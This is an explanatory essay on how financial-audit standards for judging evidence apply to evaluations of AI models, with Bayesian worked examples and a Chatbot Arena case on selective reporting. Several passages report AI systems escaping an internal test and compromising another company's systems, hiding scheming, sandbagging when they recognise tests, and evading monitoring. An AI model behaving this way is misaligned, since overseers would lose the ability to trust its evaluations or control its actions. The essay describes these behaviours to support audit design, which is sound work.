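# The reliability of developer-generated and auditor-generated evidence about AI systems

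## What counts as audit evidence about an AI system

An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation, a system or a process against predetermined criteria. In a financial audit, the best-known kind, an accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its position fairly. Audits of artificial intelligence (AI) borrow the idea and much of the vocabulary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives several reasons to audit a system: to test whether it complies with the law, meets an industry standard, or matches its developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, divides the work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties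 of a system or of the organisation behind it.

Auditors differ in how independent they are of the company they audit. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it neither employs nor hires. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, to include outside firms that the company pays. Much of the work called auditing involves no outsider. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. About two thirds were proposals or concepts, which probably explains some of the vagueness.

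### A claim to audit

Suppose a developer claims that a new language model cannot give a novice serious help with a dangerous task, such as a laboratory procedure with a pathogen.

Nobody can test the claim about the novice as it stands. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sets out how an auditor weighs evidence against a claim, a scope (which system, and which parts of it) and criteria for deciding whether the claim holds. Its example is an image classifier that must keep a required accuracy when the auditor adds a specified amount of noise to the test images. That claim nearly specifies its own test. For the claim about the novice, somebody has to settle who counts as a novice, whether the comparison is with a search engine or with no help at all, how much help is "serious", and whether success means a correct written plan or a finished product made in a laboratory.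 Financial auditors get most such choices from a reporting framework, but an AI auditor has to write them down before testing the claim.

The phrase "this model" is ambiguous too. During training, developers save snapshots of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each snapshot is a *model checkpoint*, and two checkpoints of what the public knows as one model can behave differently. The developer may also run the released model with a *safeguard classifier*, a filter that blocks user inputs and model outputs that look dangerous. Evidence that the classifier blocks questions about pathogens applies to the product but not to the model alone, which is what a thief would have after stealing the parameters.

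A single convincing demonstration refutes a claim that an AI system cannot do something, while failed attempts, however many, only support it in proportion to how hard the testers tried. The closest equivalent in accounting is the assertion of completeness, that the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them. Auditors find this assertion awkward to test because they also have to look for something that may not be there.

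### The evidence and who produces it

Six kinds of evidence could bear on the claim about the novice.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | The developer | The model's accuracy on questions about the dangerous task |
| Red-team report | The developer's staff, or contractors it hires | An account of deliberate attempts to get dangerous help out of the model |
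| Logs | The developer's own systems | What users asked, what they received, what the classifier blocked |
| Staff statements | The developer's managers and employees | Facts that appear in no document, such as whether training suppressed a capability |
| A rerun of the developer's test | An outside body, following the developer's design | Whether the reported score comes out a second time |
| A new test | An outside body, following its own design | A result on questions that the developer did not choose |

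The first four are developer-generated evidence. The last two are auditor-generated when the auditor does the work itself, and auditors call the rerun *reperformance*. If another outside body runs the test and the auditor only reads the result, the auditor must also assess that body. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents by the evidence behind them, gives a credit of 0.85 to the developer's own runs after an integrity check, 0.95 to a published set of tests that anyone can rerun, and 1.00 to tests by a party independent of both the developer and the assessor. These numbers are uncalibrated conventions, not measured rates of trustworthiness.

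Evidence about an AI system often combines developer-generated and auditor-generated material. In November 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. METR did the analysis, but Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of how its models were progressing, and interviews with its researchers. This material is still developer-generated evidence, even though an outside organization analyzed it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, but acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

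Even when an outsider designs and runs a test, the developer supplies the system being tested. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have typically tested checkpoints through an API, an interface for sending inputs to a model and receiving its outputs. The developer chooses which checkpoint the API serves and which filters apply. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, therefore discloses which model configurations it could access in each evaluation, and says in its public report when it thinks the access was inadequate.

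An auditor with all six items has to decide how much to trust each one for each claim. The developer's logs may be the best evidence anyone has about what users asked last month, but nearly useless for showing what a determined novice could extract from the model with the classifier switched off.

### The auditor's vocabulary

Financial auditors have established terms for judging evidence, and most of them also apply to AI systems. The main source is *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

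*Audit evidence* means all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, whether it supports or contradicts the company's claims. Suppose an auditor receives reassuring biology scores and then finds a logged conversation in which the model talked a beginner through a difficult step. Both are audit evidence, so the auditor cannot disregard the conversation just because the scores look more systematic.

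*Sufficiency* is the measure of the quantity of evidence. A riskier claim requires more evidence, and higher-quality evidence needs less corroboration. However, the PCAOB warns that obtaining more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for its poor quality. For example, if a developer runs twenty question-and-answer benchmarks with the same careless prompt, the twentieth score adds almost nothing to the first.

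*Relevance* is how directly a piece of evidence bears on the claim, and the novice example shows how easily evidence can lack it. SecureBio gave a pre-release checkpoint from OpenAI the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about virology laboratory methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The checkpoint scored 52.0 percent, higher than every human expert who had taken the test, and SecureBio observed no refusals. This is strong evidence about what the model can answer, but no novice took part, so a further argument is needed to connect the model's answers to a beginner's success. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In that study, novices who used language models outperformed novices who had only the internet, and even outperformed experts. But the tasks took place on a computer, so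 if the claim concerns work with pipettes and cell cultures, the study leaves out manual skill. Few studies test novices in a real laboratory.

The virology test is also more relevant when the score is low. A high score leaves open whether a beginner could use the answers. A low score, if the testers had tried hard, would support the developer's case fairly well, since a model that cannot produce the knowledge cannot pass it on. Under AS 1105, relevance depends partly on whether a procedure tests for overstatement or understatement. The usual concern with a company's profits is overstatement, but with dangerous capabilities it is understatement, because a developer that wants to release a model benefits when the danger looks small.

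*Reliability* is how far the auditor can trust a piece of evidence, given its nature, its source and the way the auditor obtained it. A score in a system card (the report that a developer publishes about a new model) is less reliable than the complete transcripts of the underlying runs, much as a photocopy is less reliable than the original document. The PCAOB has general rules for ranking sources on this basis. Evidence can be reliable without being relevant. For example, a scrupulous outside test of last year's model may be irrelevant to this year's.

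*AU-C 580 Written Representations*, a section of another set of US auditing standards, defines a *written representation* as a written statement in which management confirms certain matters to the auditor or supports other audit evidence. An older PCAOB standard accepts such statements as evidence but not as a substitute for audit procedures. AI evaluation already has a close equivalent. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, OpenAI asserted, among other things, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assertions and noted that it had assumed they were true without independently verifying them. In an earlier case, METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5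 had increased its confidence in its own results. This is a proper use of a representation, because the answers supported tests that METR had run itself. An accountant would be less comfortable with the statement about suppressed capabilities in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because METR's conclusion partly depends on it.

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. Much of it is built into the *test harness*, the software and tools that pass the model instructions, execute its commands and end the attempt. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human would need. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated about 2 hours 42 minutes in its own harness and less than one hour in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. The gap is large, though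 METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks and calls the comparison preliminary. On the claim about the novice, then, a low score could reflect a weak model or a weak harness, and the auditor cannot tell which from the score alone. Developers and outside testers disagree about who elicits better.

### Where the analogy with accounts breaks down

Financial accounts record dealings with other parties, who keep their own records. An auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can write to the bank, which replies directly to the auditor. AS 1105 calls this procedure confirmation. Hardly anyone outside the developer holds a matching record of what a model did, let alone of what it could do. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that evidence about AI agents, systems that plan and act with limited supervision, usually comes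 from the system under audit. It consists of logs, traces and self-reports that the agent, its provider or its host could alter. Cryptographic methods can make alteration detectable, but an unaltered record may still be incomplete. If an instrument reads only part of a web page, a digital fingerprint of that part is still valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 public web addresses whose operator had to exclude 82 because the instrument may have stopped reading early, in most cases at its size limit.

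Some incidents leave evidence outside the developer's own systems. When OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face could look for traces on its own machines. If a novice gets quiet help from a chatbot, however, no victim has logs to check, at least not in time.

Unlike an accountant examining a ledger, an AI auditor can also test the system itself, including in situations that have not yet arisen. Cen and Alur argue that results from *black-box access*, the ability only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, can be definitively attributed to the system. They concede that querying a model does not reveal its developers' intentions or whether they follow good practice.

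A second difficulty is that evidence about an AI system can go out of date. A balance sheet describes one date, and an accurate one stays accurate for that date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it while users change what they do with it. A new checkpoint, a more permissive classifier or a new tool could each invalidate a sound finding about the novice. A model's training history matters too. Charnock and colleagues relay a finding from the evaluator Apollo Research that scheming-related behaviour, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing a different goal, can increase during training and then stop being visible. An auditor who tests only the final checkpoint would miss this behaviour.

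The third difference is that an AI model can itself respond to being measured. Accounting offers a limited precedent. AS 1105 cautions that staff may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching, though observation does not change the stock in the warehouse. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model in which verbalised evaluation awareness, meaning reasoning text that refers to the possibility of a test, rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one phase of training. The figure covers only what appears in the text and does not by itself show that the model's scores changed. METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, and argued that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether further training merely makes models better at evading monitoring.

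It is unclear how often deliberate underperformance distorts a score. METR found no evidence of it in the reasoning text of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but called its own evidence weak. Research cited by Charnock and colleagues shows that models set up for the purpose can conceal dangerous capabilities during an evaluation. This matters for the claim about the novice because a model that performs worse whenever its input resembles a biology test gets the same low score as a model that lacks the knowledge.

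## How auditing standards rank the reliability of evidence

The PCAOB's general rules for ranking evidence are in paragraph .08 of AS 1105, and there are four:

- A knowledgeable source outside the company gives more reliable evidence than the company's own sources alone.
- Information from the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. *Controls* are the procedures by which an organisation prevents or catches errors and tampering, such as a rule that no employee can both enter and approve a payment.
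- What the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than what the auditor obtains indirectly.
- An original document is more reliable than a photocopy, a scan or any other conversion.

The PCAOB offers these rankings as generalisations. They concern only where evidence comes from and how it is handled, so an auditor can apply them before knowing what the evidence shows.

Under paragraph .05, an auditor cannot make up for weak evidence by gathering more of the same type. The auditor might instead ask people at the company to explain what happened, which auditors call *inquiry* and the PCAOB accepts as an audit procedure. But inquiry of company staff is not enough by itself to bring the risk of a wrong opinion down to an acceptable level or to support a conclusion that a control works.

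### The international standard and its proposed replacement

Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. ISA 500 covers audit evidence. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) adopted it as *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), which contains the current ISA text with local changes marked. The standard has close counterparts of the four American rules and adds a fifth, that documents are more reliable than oral evidence. For example, a written record made at the time of a meeting is more reliable than a later oral account of it.

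ISA 500 is more hedged than AS 1105. The XRB text describes its five generalisations as "subject to important exceptions" and gives two examples: an independent source may not be knowledgeable, and an expert hired by management may lack objectivity. The PCAOB's standard treats evidence from an outside source as more reliable only if the source is knowledgeable. Under ISA 500, evidence from an independent source is presumed more reliable, and the auditor has to notice if the source doesn't understand the subject. This difference matters for AI because some outside testers are fully independent but know little about the model they are testing.

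Under the PCAOB standard, more evidence of the same type "cannot" compensate for poor quality, whereas under ISA 500 more evidence "may not". ISA 500 is more precise about inquiry. Asking questions may produce evidence of a misstatement, but ordinarily it does not provide enough evidence that there is none. For example, an engineer's admission that the team prepared a test carelessly is important evidence, but an assurance that every test was sound leaves the auditor with most of the work still to do. Under ISA 500, management's refusal to provide a representation that the auditor has requested is also audit evidence.

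The IAASB is now rewriting the standard. An earlier draft, IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2022), would have replaced the general idea of considering reliability with a set of attributes for auditors to apply to both internal and external information. Regulators and other stakeholders then asked for a single project covering both evidence and auditors' responses to risk, according to *2026年６月IAASBボード会議* (甲斐 and 辻, 2026), a briefing from the Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The resulting exposure draft, IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (August 2026), is open for comment until 15 December 2026.

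Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, describes the new draft in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, where the current standard only requires them to consider it. They would look at the source and at one or more of five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias, and credibility. The list is explicitly not a checklist. The auditor decides which attributes matter for the purpose of the procedure, then either tests the controls that protect them or obtains evidence about them in another way. The AUASB does not mention whether the guidance would keep the five generalisations, so the draft may or may not still rank sources.

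For AI evidence, one advantage of the attributes over the ranking is that they help the auditor see what to check. A biology score in a system card, for example, ranks low because it comes from inside the company. Using the attributes, an auditor might find that the score is authentic (the developer did publish it) and accurate (the arithmetic is right), but incomplete, because the developer ran the test six times and published one result. The auditor then knows to ask for the other five. The disadvantage is that a lenient auditor can dismiss an inconvenient attribute as not significant in the circumstances, whereas a ranking at least requires the auditor to explain why the company's own word was good enough.

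The draft also changes what counts as evidence. According to the AUASB, information would become audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. A red-team report sent by the developer would therefore not count as audit evidence until the auditor had applied such procedures to it.

The IAASB (2026) aims to finish the standard in the last quarter of 2027. It would cover only financial statements and apply to accounting periods that begin about 18 months after approval, so roughly from the middle of 2029. The board is at an earlier stage on audits of AI systems. 甲斐 and 辻 list assurance on AI among the issues proposed for its technology catalogue in June 2026, with medium priority and a tentative plan to gather more information.

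### Why the rules usually hold

The standards give little justification for their rules. Four reasons seem to underlie them, and separating these is useful because an AI audit can satisfy one and fail another.

The most obvious reason to trust outside sources more is incentive. A bank that confirms a client's balance gains nothing if the client looks richer than it is, and may lose money if it gets its own records wrong, while the client's managers may have bonuses that depend on the figure. A source without a stake in the answer can still make mistakes, but its mistakes don't all go in the same direction. Independence is a matter of degree, and ISA 500 directs auditors to consider whether the company could influence an outside source through a relationship between them. An AI evaluator that takes no fee may still need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, which is a relationship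 of this sort, although weaker than employment.

Control over records matters even when everyone is honest, because whoever keeps a record can change it or lose part of it without outsiders noticing. Effective controls make this harder by dividing the power to change records among several people and by recording each change. In an AI company, such controls might include a register that lists every evaluation run when it starts, version histories for the test code, and restrictions on who may delete transcripts. They work better against carelessness than against senior managers, who can sometimes override them. They also protect only the record, so a developer with good controls can still accurately record that a model passed a bad test.

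A source must also be competent. The bank's independence would matter little if it didn't know the balance. An outside tester with no training in virology may give the same score to a correct laboratory procedure and a well-written but incorrect one, because they can't tell the difference.

Finally, the reliability of evidence depends on its chain of custody, meaning everyone and everything that handles it before it reaches the auditor. Before a score appears in a system card, the model produces a transcript, an automatic grader marks it, a script averages the marks, an analyst chooses which average to report, and an editor writes the sentence. Each step could introduce an error or drop an important detail. For this reason, auditing standards treat direct evidence as more reliable than indirect evidence, and originals as more reliable than copies. When a company receives information from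 outside and passes it on electronically, the PCAOB also requires the auditor to test either whether the company modified it or the controls over how the company received and kept it. A contractor's red-team report that reaches the auditor through the developer seems to be the same kind of case, and the simplest remedy is for the auditor to get the report directly from the contractor.

The rule that originals are more reliable than copies applies differently to digital material. A photocopy can hide an erasure, but an exact copy of a transcript file is as reliable as the original file. The evidence becomes less reliable when the transcript is converted or summarized.

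### AI evidence under each rule

The PCAOB wrote its rules for audits of company accounts and internal financial controls. The table applies them by analogy to the six kinds of evidence about the claim that a model cannot give a novice serious help with a dangerous task.

| Evidence | Independent and knowledgeable source? | Do the developer's controls matter? | Does the auditor obtain it directly? | Original or conversion? |
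|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | Knowledgeable, not independent | Yes: over test code, grading and the list of runs | No | A summary of the transcripts |
| Red-team report | Staff are not independent; contractors are partly so, and their knowledge varies | Yes: over which attempts enter the report | No | A summary of the attempts |
| Logs | Not independent | Yes: over what the system records and who can delete it | Only if the auditor queries the logging system | Original if complete, otherwise an extract |
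| Staff statements | Often the most knowledgeable, not independent | Hardly | The answer, yes; the facts behind it, no | Oral, unless someone writes it down |
| A rerun of the developer's test | An independent tester, with the developer's design | Yes: over the model and test files it supplies | Yes, if the auditor runs it | Original transcripts |
| A new test | Independent, with less knowledge of the model | Yes: over the model it supplies | Yes, if the auditor runs it | Original transcripts |

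Logs rank low by source because the developer's own systems produce them, but they can rank high by form because a complete log is an original record, made at the time of the event and not written for an audit. If the developer has good controls over its logging system, an auditor could reasonably prefer the logs to a red-team report from a contractor who tested for two days.

ISA 500 treats watching someone apply a control as direct evidence and asking whether they apply it as indirect evidence, even though the auditor hears the answer in person. When an engineer says that training did not suppress any biology knowledge, the auditor has direct evidence of what the engineer said but only indirect evidence about the training.

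Red-team reports have a further problem that the ranking does not cover. Red-teamers choose the prompts that look most likely to work, which is sensible for finding failures. The PCAOB does not count this kind of selection as sampling and does not allow auditors to project the results onto the whole population. If 3 of 200 chosen attacks succeed, the auditor may not conclude that 1.5 percent of dangerous requests from the public would succeed. The true rate could be far lower, or higher if the red-teamers missed a method that users find later.

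The bottom two rows do best overall, but both share the weakness that the developer supplies the model. An outside evaluator may add a caveat to its report, for instance that it assumed the checkpoint it tested was the one on sale. When a third party provides evidence with restrictions, limitations or disclaimers, AS 1105 requires the auditor to evaluate how they affect its reliability. If the report's conclusion depends on the assumption, the report is only about as reliable as the developer's word on that point.

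### Two conflicts

The PCAOB's rule on sources favors those that are both knowledgeable and independent. In accounting, a source such as a bank is usually both. With AI models, sources tend not to be both, because the party that knows the most about a model is its developer. The developer knows things that an outsider with three weeks of API access may not, such as what was in the training data, which prompts worked on earlier checkpoints, and which results looked strange.

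The rule ranks a knowledgeable, independent source above internal sources alone, but it doesn't cover an independent source that lacks knowledge, so it doesn't settle which source to prefer here. It also doesn't require the auditor to choose, because the PCAOB's text makes the comparison with evidence that comes *only* from inside the company. An auditor can ask the developer for its best prompts, tools and list of suspected weaknesses, then run the test and mark the answers without the developer. The result then comes from the auditor but draws on some of the developer's knowledge. A developer that wants a low score could hand over mediocre prompts, so the auditor should treat the developer's help as a minimum and try to improve on it.

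The second conflict is between reliability and relevance. The ranking covers only reliability, but evidence must also be relevant to be useful. ISA 500 gives the example of the debts a company owes its suppliers. If the concern is that the accounts overstate these debts, the auditor can check the debts listed. If the concern is that the accounts understate them, even a careful check of the listed debts is irrelevant, because the missing debts are not on the list. The auditor has to look instead at unpaid invoices, statements from suppliers, and payments made after the end of the year.

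A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is like the second case. Rerunning the developer's biology benchmark shows whether the published score is right, but it won't reveal a capability that the benchmark doesn't measure. The equivalents of unpaid invoices would be transcripts in which real users got dangerous help, results from testers who prompted the model differently, or the performance of a version with extra training on biology. Some of this evidence comes from the developer and ranks low for reliability, but it may still be more useful than an error-free rerun because it bears on whether the model has the capability.

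Evidence of uneven quality can also be more convincing when combined. According to the New Zealand text, an auditor ordinarily gets more assurance from consistent evidence of different kinds, or from different sources, than from the same items considered individually. How much more depends on whether the items could all be wrong for the same reason.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 0.2 before any testing. The developer has a test, and the auditor has designed another. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.95, and the remaining 5 percent of results are false alarms, perhaps from a badly marked question. A dangerous model passes the developer's test with probability 0.5 and the auditor's with probability 0.2, because in this example the auditor tries harder to draw out what the model can do. These numbers are illustrative,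 and a real auditor's test could easily be worse than the developer's.

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of danger after a pass:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(dangerous) × P(pass | dangerous) ÷ [P(dangerous) × P(pass | dangerous) + P(safe) × P(pass | safe)]

For the developer's test, the probability that a model that passes is dangerous is (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.10 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.12. It may be easier to imagine 1,000 models, 200 dangerous and 800 safe, and count how many of each pass.

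| Result | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 200 | 800 | 0.20 |
| Pass on the developer's test | 100 | 760 | 0.12 |
| Pass on the auditor's test | 40 | 760 | 0.05 |
| Pass on both, with independent errors | 20 | 722 | 0.03 |
| Pass on the developer's test and on the auditor's exact repeat of it, with the same flaw | 100 | 760 | 0.12 |
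| Pass on an irrelevant test | 190 | 760 | 0.20 |

The value of a pass depends on how likely a dangerous model is to pass, divided by how likely a safe model is to pass. This ratio is about 0.53 for the developer's test and about 0.21 for the auditor's, and a smaller ratio makes a pass more reassuring. An irrelevant test has a ratio of 1. For example, if 95 percent of models pass a perfectly run general chemistry exam, whether or not they are dangerous, a pass leaves the auditor's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.20. A pass on the developer's mediocre test of the right question lowers that estimate to 0.12.

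The two rows that combine results differ only in whether the tests' errors are independent, meaning that a dangerous model that passed the developer's test is no more likely than any other dangerous model to pass the auditor's. If the errors are independent, the two tests together bring the figure to 0.03. If the auditor instead repeats the developer's test with the same weak prompt and answer key, the 100 dangerous models that passed the first time pass again, and the auditor learns nothing more about whether a model is dangerous. The repeat does show whether the developer got the score it reported, which is useful if the auditor suspects that the score was made up or miscopied.

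The same arithmetic helps to explain the rule that quantity cannot replace quality. If five tests were each as weak as the developer's but had independent errors, only about 6 of the 200 dangerous models would pass all five, along with about 619 of the 800 safe ones. A model that passed all five would then have a probability of about 0.01 of being dangerous, which is lower than after passing the auditor's single stronger test. If the five tests shared one flaw, the probability would be 0.12. So the PCAOB is right to limit its prohibition to evidence "of the same type", and ISA 500 is right that more evidence "may not" be enough, since sometimes it is. However, about 181 of the safe models would fail at least one of the five independent tests, and each failure would have to be investigated.

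Suppose instead that the model passes the developer's test and fails the auditor's. Of the 1,000 models, 80 dangerous ones and 38 safe ones would produce this pattern, so the probability of danger is about 0.68, only slightly lower than the 0.80 implied by the auditor's result alone. Still, about a third of such cases are false alarms. When evidence from two sources is inconsistent, AS 1105 and ISA 500 require the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve it, rather than simply accept the higher-ranked source. Here the auditor would probably start by reading the transcripts of the failed test, to see whether the model gave dangerous help or the grader misread a harmless answer.

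Two sources of evidence can also share errors when neither repeats the other's claims. Suppose that 20 of the 200 dangerous models recognise when someone is testing them and deliberately underperform, so that they pass every test. Suppose also that 100 dangerous models still pass the developer's test and 40 still pass the auditor's, and that the errors are independent for the other 180. Then about 29 dangerous models pass both tests instead of 20, and the probability of danger after two passes is about 0.04 instead of 0.03. The increase is small, but further tests of the same sort would also pass those 20 models, even though the developer and the auditor are separate organisations with different tests. To find them, the auditor would need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as measurements of its internal activations or records of what it did when it had no reason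 to suspect a test.

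## How a developer's own evaluation results can mislead

The worked example assumed that the developer's test was weaker than the auditor's but that the developer reported its result faithfully. A developer can also mislead readers about its model, sometimes unintentionally, while publishing only true numbers. The table lists six ways this happens.

| What goes wrong | What an outsider sees | What stays hidden | Effect on the result |
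|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports one run out of many | A single score | The number of other runs, and their scores | Too high if it keeps the best run, too low if it keeps the worst |
| It leaves out unfavourable tests | A table of results with no visible gap | The tests it ran and dropped | Either way |
| It trains the model on test material | A high score | The contents of the training data | Too high |
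| It elicits weakly | A low score | How hard the testers tried | Too low |
| It tests a version other than the one it deploys | The name of a product | The checkpoint, settings and filters behind the score | Either way |
| It changes a threshold after seeing the result | A score on the safe side of a line | Where the line stood on the day of the test | The score is right, but the conclusion may be wrong |

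Careful, honest staff can produce misleading results, partly because people tend to check an unwelcome result harder than a welcome one. Suppose an automatic grader marks 100 answers and makes six mistakes, rejecting three correct answers and accepting three wrong ones. The mistakes cancel out, so the score is right. A team that hoped for a higher score checks the rejected answers, finds the three correct ones, and adds 3 points. Each correction is justified, but the score is now 3 points too high because nobody checked the accepted answers.

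### The direction of the error

For a dangerous capability, as in the claim about the novice, an auditor looks for understatement, because a high score may delay the release or oblige the developer to add safeguards. Buyers and journalists use commercial benchmarks to compare models, so a developer gains from a high score there and the auditor looks for overstatement. In the grading example, the auditor would therefore read the accepted answers on the coding test and the rejected answers on the virology test.

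Training on test questions raises a model's score and weak elicitation lowers it, whichever result the developer would prefer. If the questions are about virology, training on them makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. A developer will rarely elicit its own model weakly on a coding benchmark, because a low score would hurt the developer. But it often publishes rivals' scores beside its own, and it gains nothing from getting the best out of a competitor's model. On a dangerous-capability test, nobody at the company has a commercial reason to try a fifth prompt after four have failed.

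Some tests are used for both marketing and safety decisions. A high score at finding software vulnerabilities may help sell a model to security firms, but it may also exceed a threshold in the developer's safety policy. The auditor can't infer the likely bias from the subject of the test and has to ask what the company was using the score for.

### The best of many runs

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model would answer 60 percent correctly over an unlimited supply of similar questions. Its score on any particular 100 will vary by luck. The *standard error*, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

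√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points,

where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions.

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model on 100 questions and reports the highest score. Every variant has a true accuracy of 60 percent, so each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy. The developer should therefore expect to report about 67.5 percent, which is 7.5 points too high. A single variant has about a 2.5 percent chance of scoring 70 or more, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 22 percent.

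The expected excess grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as the test gets longer.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess, 100 questions | Expected excess, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 27 | 9.8 points | 3.1 points |

These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent. If ten near-copies of a model all get the same 60 questions right, they all score 60, and picking the highest score adds no excess. Real variants probably fall between these two cases, so the excess is smaller than the table shows. If the variants differ in real quality, picking the best one is also a sensible way to develop a product, and only the part of its lead that came from luck is misleading.

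Reporting a margin of error only partly helps when a developer publishes the best of several scores. A 95 percent interval is meant to contain the true accuracy 95 times in 100, but an interval drawn around the best of ten independent scores contains it only about 78 times in 100.

Still, knowing the standard error lets a reader rule out some explanations. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent, against 29.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 24.7 for Claude Fable 5. With that much noise, keeping the best of ten variants would add roughly 5 to 7 points to a score. That is far too little to explain Fable 5.1's lead, but more than the gap between the two older models.

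The error is reversed for dangerous capabilities, where a developer that reported the lowest of the ten scores would understate the result by 7.5 points on average. Reporting the highest score is the cautious choice, and often the realistic one, because someone who wants to misuse a model can also try many prompts and keep the one that works.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

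"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, found that some companies tested several unreleased variants under false names and did not have to publish the scores of those they withdrew. From January to March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Reka, a start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Visitors to the site would have seen only the models that the companies later released.

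To measure the benefit of this practice, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. The identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper discloses that most of its authors work at Cohere or its research laboratory and that Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. It reports its simulation of the gain from private testing less carefully, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

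LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It denied that its policy was secret or favoured large companies, saying that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said that the differences between the identical copies' scores were within the expected statistical noise.

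That last point is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that keeps the best of many scores is exploiting noise. Singh and colleagues give margins of roughly 20 points either side for the two copies. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, one standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible if each variant had collected more votes. The two sides seem to agree on the mechanism and disagree about the size of the effect.

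Eleven extra points would have moved Google from third place to first in March 2026. The leading scores that month were 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field.

LMArena's better argument is that votes keep arriving after a model's release. The earlier selection doesn't affect these new votes, so the advantage fades. The company said that if more than 10 models had been in private testing at once, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A score in a system card doesn't become more accurate in this way, since the developer usually measures it once and publishes it.

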